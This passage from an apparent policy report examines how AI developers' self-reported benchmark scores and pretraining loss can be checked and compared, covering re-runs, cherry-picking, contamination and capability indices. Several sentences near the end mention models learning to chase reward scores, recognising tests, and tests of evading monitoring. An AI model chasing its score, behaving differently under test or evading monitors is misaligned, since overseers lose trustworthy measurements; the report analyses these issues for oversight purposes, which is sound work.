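Supervisors' motives are not always neutral either. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2015 study by Bird and colleagues, which found signs that the Fed had made results look better for large banks and worse for poorly capitalised ones.

An official model seems better for comparing banks' capital, because the banks cannot adjust it in their own favour. Banks' own tests are better for assessing how well they understand their risks. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends running both at the same time, with separate sets of models. Outsiders could learn from the differences only if both results were public. SAFE noted in its study of the 2018 test that the EBA did not publish the benchmarks it used to check how banks turned the scenario into credit losses.

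Another option is to reduce what banks can gain from a good result. Tarullo leans reluctantly towards separating the US test from capital requirements and raising the ordinary requirements to compensate. Banks would then have less reason to lobby for a predictable test, and the Fed could vary its scenarios more freely. But both the banks and the Fed would probably pay less attention to a test with weaker consequences.

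### Lessons for testing AI

Judge's study of stress tests belongs to a Microsoft series on what AI testing can learn from other fields. One of its main points is that a rigorous test depends on a plan for bad results. Before the 2009 test, Congress had given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to support any bank that failed to raise enough capital from investors. This allowed regulators to run a harsh test and publish the results. Judge argues that without such support, regulators hesitate to reveal weaknesses because the news could make a crisis worse.

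For AI, this suggests deciding before a test what will happen if a model proves dangerous. A developer that has already announced a release date and has no alternative product has a reason to keep the test mild. The comparison with banks is imperfect because new capital can cover a bank's losses whatever caused them. A developer has no equivalent reserve to offset a dangerous capability, so it would have to add effective safeguards or withhold the model.

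Judge also points out that regulators in 2009 could base their scenario on a crisis already under way. Tests for AI harms that have not yet happened have to rely on imagined scenarios, as most later bank tests do. Smaller downturns are common, so later bank losses provide at least a partial check on the models. A rare and severe AI harm may have no equally useful record of smaller cases.

Unlike the Fed, which replaces banks' models with its own, an AI regulator also cannot replace a developer's model, because that model is what it wants to measure. It could impose an official harness instead, but developers might tune their models to it, much as US banks try to copy the Fed's model.

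An ordinary AI benchmark also has nothing equivalent to a bank's portfolio. A common threat scenario, such as criminals trying to use a chatbot to write malicious software, would be closer to a stress test. Each developer would estimate the harm given its own users and safeguards. Their estimates could then differ because of real differences in risk as well as differences in method.

The approach of Niepmann and Stebunovs would work better for AI than it does for banks. Suppose a developer's old model scored 60 in the last round and its new model scores 72 under new test conditions. If the new model scores 63 under the old conditions, the change of model accounts for only 3 of the 12 points in that comparison. The developer could also run the old model under the new conditions. A score of 69 would mean the new conditions raise both models' scores equally, while a score of 60 would mean they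 raise only the new model's. Niepmann and Stebunovs had to estimate such combinations, but an AI developer could run them directly if it kept its old models and harnesses in working order.

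## Re-running the scores that AI developers publish

Outsiders can check a developer's self-run test by repeating it on any model they can download or buy access to. If the model and questions are the same, any difference in score must come from the test conditions or from chance, as in the government institutes' joint exercises.

### Eight developers and one science test

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, with the provider's default temperature, an empty system prompt and no worked examples.

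| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
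| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores agree closely with its own and that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven developers' scores averaged 1.1 points more than Epoch's, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

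Epoch's test could have missed a modest overstatement, because with a standard error of 2.7 points, a difference is significant only if it exceeds about 5 points. The standard errors are also probably too large for this comparison, because they include variation from the choice of questions, and Epoch and the developers used the same questions. A sharper test would require knowing how many runs each developer's score is based on.

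Using one model per developer also left out a much larger gap. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch believes different settings caused the gap but could not identify them, because those reporting scores often do not disclose the prompts and temperature they used.

The outsider's score is not always the better one either. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% in Epoch's runs, below the 25% that guessing among the four options would give. They formatted their answers poorly, and Epoch gives no points for an answer in the wrong format.

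*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader comparison from the AI safety fellowship SPAR, found a larger gap. It used 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an independent evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

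SPAR's estimate is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests. The scores came from existing databases, and AI models matched model and benchmark names and helped judge whether the methods were comparable. SPAR's *How We Built This* mentions an audit that found 27 methodological problems. It also calls a gap of 0.2 points typical of the average, which does not fit an average of 5.0. Still, in both comparisons, developers' scores tend to be a little higher than outsiders', by perhaps 1 to 5 points, and by more on some tests than on others.

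American and Chinese developers overstate their scores by similar amounts on average, but individual developers may overstate by different amounts, which may affect their ranking.

### Tests of agents

Re-run scores seem to match published ones less closely when the model works through a scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with Epoch's scaffold, against the 76.3% that OpenAI had reported, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). GPT-5.2 scored 74%, closer to OpenAI's figure. The post attributes GPT-5.1's eight-point gap to the scaffold, which fits the experiments that changed only the scaffold.

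The choice of tasks probably contributed little. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. When Epoch removed the same 16 tasks from GPT-5 Mini's results on a public leaderboard, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

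In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, then retested the main models. The models' scores rose significantly, although the models themselves had not changed. Anyone comparing Epoch's earlier scores with the developers' might have accused the developers of exaggerating, when part of the gap came from Epoch's weaker set-up. An outsider's score for an agent is therefore better treated as a minimum than as the true value.

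Re-runs work best when the original tester has documented the method. IBM Research describes a re-run of tasks from the leaderboard of HELM, a widely used harness. Most of the new scores matched the official ones, and the researchers traced the mismatches to procedural faults.

### Comparing scores that already exist

Re-running every published score would be expensive, so two related projects compare scores that different organisations have already produced. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and a public database for evaluation results. Each record gives the score and, where available, the settings, the service or software that ran the model, and whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test. Converters translate the output of three common harnesses into this format.

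By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. When two results conflict, the database keeps both. LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and investigators traced the gap to differences between the harnesses. Contributors can also attach a model's answer to every question, which would allow paired comparisons that are usually impossible with developers' separate reports.

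*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes its scores from this database. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with 101,843 results according to the abstract and 101,955 according to the main text. Its software first matches names that can refer to the same model, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then links each score to a particular benchmark, subset and metric, so that accuracy on a whole mathematics test is not compared with accuracy on only the algebra questions.

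If at least two results remain for the same model, benchmark and metric, the software checks whether they differ by more than 5%. It checks for differences between set-ups and between organisations separately, and lists any recorded settings that differ, such as the temperature or the number of worked examples. Reuel and colleagues call this check the comparability signal.

Only one party reported scores for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark that Reuel and colleagues examined, so most scores cannot be compared with another party's. Among the roughly 900 other combinations, 7.2% showed a difference of more than 5% between parties. But in the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 (52%) showed a difference that large. Most of the 900 combinations probably lack scores on a common metric. If so, 52% is the better guide to how often organisations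 disagree.

That figure is compatible with Epoch's finding of close agreement, because Epoch ran one benchmark with consistent settings, while the 181 cases include whatever settings each organisation chose. The 5% threshold is also not adjusted for chance variation. Two extra correct answers on a 30-question test raise the score by 6.7 points and trigger the warning. A 4-point difference on a 10,000-question test would not trigger it, although the difference would almost certainly be real.

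The records rarely contain enough detail to explain a disagreement. Temperature is missing from 93.9% of the cases, and the output length limit is missing from 95.6%. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported scores, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none.

Developers probably disclose some settings. Google, for example, stated its sampling settings for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some settings may appear in a footnote or technical report but never reach the database. IBM Research says that model providers disclose the temperature less than 25% of the time, which suggests that the rate depends a good deal on how one counts. Readers who rely on the database usually cannot tell whether two scores come from comparable tests.

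### Choosing what to publish

A re-run can check only the scores that a developer chose to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements analysed.

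Developers can make one of two equally good models look better by choosing which scores to publish. Suppose models A and B have the same average over ten benchmarks, but each leads by 4 points on a different five. A's developer publishes only the five on which A leads, and B's developer publishes all ten. A then leads on every benchmark that both developers published. Outsiders who re-ran the tests would confirm all fifteen published scores, and A would still appear to be better.

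A developer that leaves a benchmark out of an announcement did not necessarily score badly on it. Developers build models for different purposes, and further scores may appear in technical reports and model cards, which Baack and colleagues left out. Developers also present the same benchmark in different ways. They presented LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as a test of coding in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others they called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once used it to show "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

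Developers can also choose which version of a model to submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, the site where people vote on pairs of AI answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests N versions and keeps the one with the highest score publishes

best score = max(score 1, score 2, ..., score N)

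Each score depends partly on luck, and the highest-scoring version tends to be a lucky one. The expected best score is therefore higher than the expected score of a single version, even if all the versions are equally good.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference is within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from luck.

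The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 versions. LMArena replied that the simulation's spread between versions was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since many of the study's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models. The simulated gains look too large to come from luck alone, because the identical copies differed by only 17 points.

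LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as people cast new votes after a model's release. Under its September 2025 policy, every developer may test several versions, and LMArena marks the top scorer's result as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should remove the effect of luck on the score, but not the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers that advantage legitimate because it helps developers find their best models. When developers are compared, however, the one with more versions to choose from can fit its model more closely to this test.

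A fixed set of questions has no fresh votes to correct the bias. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyses a developer that tries H versions of a system on the same M questions and reports the best score. The bias grows roughly in line with

σ × √(2 log H) / √M

where σ is the standard deviation of the score on a single question. With 500 questions and 75% accuracy, the formula gives 4.2 points for ten versions and 5.9 for a hundred. The actual bias is smaller, because the formula is conservative. But of two equally good developers, the one that tried more versions will still tend to publish the higher score.

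An outsider who re-runs the winning version on the same questions removes the luck of the original run, but not the luck of questions that happened to suit that version. Holding back some questions for the final score works better, and the network of government institutes recommends this for tuning prompts. In the paper's experiments, a method of this kind kept the bias below half a point.

### Training on the test and tuning to it

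A contaminated model reproduces its score when an outsider re-runs the test, because the memorised answers are in its weights. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for such memorisation, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced details of the official fixes from short hints about the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to reproduce much of the task description and the fix.

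Such knowledge helps most on badly designed tasks. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function or parameter name that the instructions never mentioned. On one such task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter called "edit_only" from the software's release notes. A model not trained on those notes could write a working fix and still fail.

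OpenAI's evidence shows that all three developers' models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points each gained as a result, so nobody can correct the ranking. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

A developer can also tune its model to a test without training on the actual questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar questions. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

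LMArena objected that the result is weak evidence of how real users would vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment still shows that training on similar questions can raise a model's score far more than its general ability. Developers had unequal access to such questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%.

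### How fully developers describe their tests

An outsider who cannot repeat a test has to judge it from the developer's description. This matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, where developers often keep the questions private. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. STREAM is a checklist of what a report on chemical and biological tests should disclose.

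For each test, two of the three researchers usually scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object. The Opus 4 report fully or partly met no more than 11 of the 23 criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, so other developers probably disclosed less.

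There were 7 criteria that no report met, even partly. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Other gaps would be easy to close, because one developer had already disclosed what another left out. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts. The other two reports gave scores for human experts but no confidence intervals.

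A developer's choice of test version can mislead even when it is disclosed. OpenAI used a version of the same test with one correct option per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the test's maker, later ran the harder version, in which the model has to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been unable to detect the improvement. OpenAI did not conceal its choice, since it stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But if one developer used the easier version and another the harder one, their scores would not be comparable, and re-running each would not reveal the problem unless somebody noticed the difference in format.

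The missing settings in *Evaluation Cards* do not show whether reporting has improved since 2025, because its results cover different tests and mix old and new models. But none of its records for agent benchmarks contained the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's work.

### What outsiders cannot run

A successful re-run is useful to customers because it shows that someone with the same public access can obtain the developer's score. But the public model may not be the one that the developer tested. In 2025, the released version of o3 scored lower than OpenAI's first results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version, said that the public model was a different one, tuned for chat and run with less computing power. Epoch also said that the two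 tests might have used different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290. OpenAI's first score could therefore have been correct for a model that the public could not use.

Settings and software cause the same difficulty. Google used an internal harness to test Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro, so an outsider could repeat that test only approximately. If a developer never releases a model, outsiders need special permission to re-run its tests.

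Re-runs also arrive late. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 essay, notes that independent evaluators test models after release and that their results are cited less often than other figures. In October 2026, the best score on Scale Labs' standardised leaderboard for the original SWE-Bench Pro was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1. The highest developer-reported score was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Several leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, had no standardised score, so buyers could compare them on that benchmark only by using the developers' own figures.

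Public access can be inadequate for re-running tests of dangerous capabilities. A released model may refuse to answer the test questions, whereas the developer can test it with its safeguards switched off. When the model refuses, a low score obtained by an outsider is weak evidence of what it could do without those safeguards.

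## Pretraining loss reported by each developer

Benchmark scores depend on prompts, scaffolds and graders, and an outsider who re-runs a test may get refusals instead of answers. Pretraining loss avoids most of these problems because the model doesn't have to answer anything. At each point in a fixed text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their pretraining losses and agree on limits based partly on them.

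### From probabilities to a score

For a text of N tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + ... + ln p(N)]

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is e to the power L. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is simply the loss.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss is their average, 0.80 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The perplexity is about 2.2, which means the average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

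This calculation involves no randomness, so two runs should differ only by rounding. The main remaining test condition is how much earlier text the model can see, since a model predicts the last line of a file better when it is given everything before that line than when it starts halfway through. Participants can set a rule for this in one sentence, which they could hardly do for a scaffold.

### What OpenAI published and proposed

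OpenAI reported 13 models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The condition would be concrete, such as having a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Other measurements would also count towards the limit.

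One argument for using loss is that it tracks a possible feedback loop. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, points out that clever ideas lower the loss and that models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas. Loss also stays informative across generations of models, while most benchmarks become too easy. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers loss a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers now gain so much from using their computers more efficiently.

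The choice of limit is urgent because recent progress has been fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A developer would need about three years to get from 0.76 to 0.69 at the earlier rate, but five or six months at the later one.

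The cause of the break is disputed. gw (2026) argues in a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once and had spare computing power to use. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to automation, although AI has contributed to the design of its newest models. If that is right, the faster rate may partly be a one-off catch-up, and extending the line into 2027 would be risky.

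Pachocki concedes that loss has weaknesses as a shared measure. Developers use different evaluation texts and train on different mixtures of data. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and it misses progress made after pretraining, such as the step-by-step reasoning that greatly improved models' abilities. Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict a text perfectly, and the value of that floor is unknown. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a tenth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.40, but a fifth if it is 0.60.

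### Tokens and bytes

Each developer's model reads text through a tokeniser, software that splits the text into tokens. One tokeniser may treat a common word as a single token while another splits it into three. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. If two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 240 nats, the one that reads it as 300 tokens has a loss of 0.80 nats per token and the one that reads it as 400 tokens has a loss of 0.60.

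Dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, solves this problem because everyone's copy of the text has the same number of them:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats into bits. In the following invented example, the conversion reverses the order of two developers.

| | Nats per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
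|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.289 |
| Developer B | 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.297 |

Developer B seems to be 10% ahead on loss per token but is about 3% behind on loss per byte, because its tokens are shorter and each one contains less to predict. Loss per byte still depends very slightly on the tokeniser, because most texts can be split into tokens in several ways and the usual calculation counts only one of them.

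The tokeniser may matter even within OpenAI's own series. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. The published loss fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.904 for GPT-4o. Tokens 1% longer on average would raise the loss by 1%, which is more than that difference. The 2026 acceleration is much harder to explain by a change of tokeniser, because a new tokeniser would have to make tokens about 16% shorter to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 by itself.

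Microsoft has shown that two developers can compare losses directly. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, reported that its MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation text, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser, so the figures needed no conversion. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's text a special case and expects that comparisons with other developers may need to use different texts and measure loss in bits per byte.

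### What the conversion leaves in

Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenisers but not between test texts. Repetitive code is easier to predict than dense prose, so a developer that tests on repetitive code will report a lower figure than one that tests on dense prose, even if their models are equally good.

Even when models are tested on the same text, a model has an advantage if its training data resemble that text. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of its chart because, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability. The same problem could affect comparisons between companies. Programmers at one firm share habits and internal libraries, so a model trained on some of the firm's code will predict the rest more easily. If the firm's models helped to write the code, the advantage could be larger.

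Suppose developers A and B each test both their models on both companies' code, with these results in bits per byte:

| | A's code | B's code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.305 |
| B's model | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.305 |

Each model gets the best result on its own company's code, and their averages are equal. If each developer tested only its own model on its own code, A would appear to lead by 0.28 to 0.31. MAI-2's result on OpenAI's code may therefore understate how good it is compared with OpenAI's models.

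Leakage distorts loss just as contamination distorts benchmark scores. Programmers reuse code, so a sample kept out of training may still have near-copies in the training data, and a model that has memorised a copied file will predict it almost perfectly.

The amount of text matters too. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 files, and a model's average loss per file has a standard deviation of 0.3 across them. The standard error of its overall loss is 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.009. If two developers use separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between their losses is about 0.013, so they could not be confident of a gap smaller than about 0.026.

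Testing two models on the same files and comparing their losses file by file greatly reduces the standard error of the difference. If the two models' losses have a correlation of 0.99 across files, that standard error falls to about 0.0013. A small sample can therefore be large enough to compare OpenAI's models with one another but too small to establish a loss level for comparison with other companies' models. The sample could also consist of unusual code, which its standard error would not reveal.

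### A text that every developer could use

Researchers used to evaluate language models on shared texts. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two of them, WikiText and the Penn Treebank. From these, it estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Both texts have been public for years, so a developer using them today would have to make sure its training data contained no copies.

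A new shared text would have to be unpublished, and preferably written after the participants had finished collecting their data. It should not come from any participant or its models. It would need to include code, ordinary prose, mathematics and several languages, so that no developer's choice of training data decided the result. It would also need enough separate documents to measure small differences. The organiser would have to set how much context the models receive and whether context carries over from one document to the next.

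A developer that holds the text has an advantage over its competitors, but has to show them its own material. An independent holder, such as a standards agency or an evaluation group, avoids both problems. It could send the text to developers after they have frozen their models and collect the loss on each document, but the text would then be unsafe for the next round because developers would have seen it. It could instead keep the text and run the models itself, but few developers would hand over the parameters of an unreleased base model. The first option seems more practical, because replacing the text takes less work than making a new benchmark, where someone has to write questions and check answers.

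### Anthropic's reply

When OpenAI published its data, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspected that similar figures for Anthropic were among the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

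In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Within one company, the text and usually the tokeniser stay the same, so a sudden change in slope must have another cause. Dividing one slope by another also cancels out a change of units. If OpenAI had reported bits per byte with a constant tokeniser, both of METR's slopes would be smaller, but the second would still be 7.1 times the first. The unknown floor still limits this comparison, because a curve measured on more predictable text may flatten sooner.

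Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with AECI, Anthropic's in-house index of general capability. The last column adds Epoch AI's public index, with confidence intervals.

| | OpenAI's loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
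|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. The two models' intervals don't overlap, so the difference in capability isn't just noise in the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The rise from 130 to 133 is within the margin of error, but the rise from 130 to 140 is probably real.

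The objection applies to years of progress. thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although those models score 126 and 152 on Epoch's index. The date of the recent acceleration also differs between the index and the loss. Epoch AI puts it in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, and METR puts it in February 2026.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game a limit. A developer close to a limit wants a high loss, unlike one comparing itself with competitors, and making a model predict worse is easy. For example, the developer could leave most code out of pretraining and add it later, so that the base model does badly on a test made of code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the training recipe and the format of the evaluation text among the things that can change the loss. Pachocki also notes that the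 boundary between training phases can blur. A rule would therefore have to state when in training the developer freezes the model and measures its loss.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score. Kaplan points to Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment as evidence that stronger pretraining doesn't make models behave worse. The scores, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But these models differ in more than their pretraining, and Kaplan acknowledges that the scores are harder to interpret because models are getting better at recognising tests.

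Kaplan would use capability benchmarks for finished models and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, rather than a single threshold on loss. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would also bring in resident outside auditors and wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. This would extend Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which already reports how much research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power.

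Much of this is compatible with the original proposal, since Pachocki also wanted limits based on several measurements. The disagreement is mainly about how much those limits should depend on loss. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's analysis, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around, and hopes that other companies will publish theirs. thezvi argues that they should do so even if the figures are not comparable between companies at first, because it matters most initially to compare each company's models with its own earlier ones. That seems right for spotting an acceleration, but it doesn't help with a common limit, since 0.70 on one company's code is a different requirement from 0.70 on another's. The newsletter also raises a more basic objection, that loss and mathematical ability may have improved together without one causing the other, because almost everything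 about these models improves over time.

### One scale for different benchmarks

The capability index that Kaplan wants to use alongside loss has to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. A common form of the equation is

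expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Software finds the values that best fit all the available scores. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online digest of the method, explains, a model therefore doesn't need a score on every benchmark.

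Suppose a is 1 throughout. Model A scores 73% on benchmark X and model B scores 73% on benchmark Y, so each model is 1 unit above the benchmark it took. These two scores alone don't show which model is more capable. A third model scores 50% on X and 27% on Y, which puts it level with X and 1 unit below Y. Y is therefore 1 unit harder than X, and B is 1 unit more capable than A, although A and B never took the same test.

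The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, without confidence intervals, which suggests that it uses these two models to fix the scale.

Linking benchmarks in this way corrects for their difficulty but not for how testers ran them. In the example, suppose the third model scored only 27% on Y because its tester used a poor harness, and would have scored 50% with a good one. Then Y is no harder than X, and A and B are equally capable. One poor run of the third model, which nobody was trying to compare, gave B a false lead of 1 unit.

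Using many benchmarks reduces this problem if the effects of test conditions vary independently. For example, if these effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 units on each of 25 equally informative benchmarks, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.06. But a developer whose scaffold adds 0.3 units on every benchmark keeps the whole advantage, because the equation can't separate it from capability. The equation could include a term for the harness, but estimating it would require scores for the same models in several harnesses, much as the anchor-model remedy does.

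An index's trend can also depend on test conditions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, although other measures did accelerate. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have prepared models for such restricted conditions. If so, an index built from less restrictive tests partly measures how well models use tools and extra attempts.

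Anthropic's version of the index shares this weakness and is harder for others to check. *Epoch AI*, an entry in the same digest, describes an index of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The two scores for each of the four OpenAI models in the table differ by at most slightly more than 2 points, but this is weak confirmation because both versions probably rely on many of the same results.

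The index is probably least certain for unreleased models, because their scores depend more on Anthropic's private tests. dprkay (2026) warns in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post about METR's chart of the index, that the error bars are wide enough that an apparent acceleration could be noise. If OpenAI built its own version from its private benchmarks, the two companies' newest models would be linked mainly through older models and public tests, so an error in those few shared results would shift the whole comparison.

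## Rules and checks for participants who test themselves

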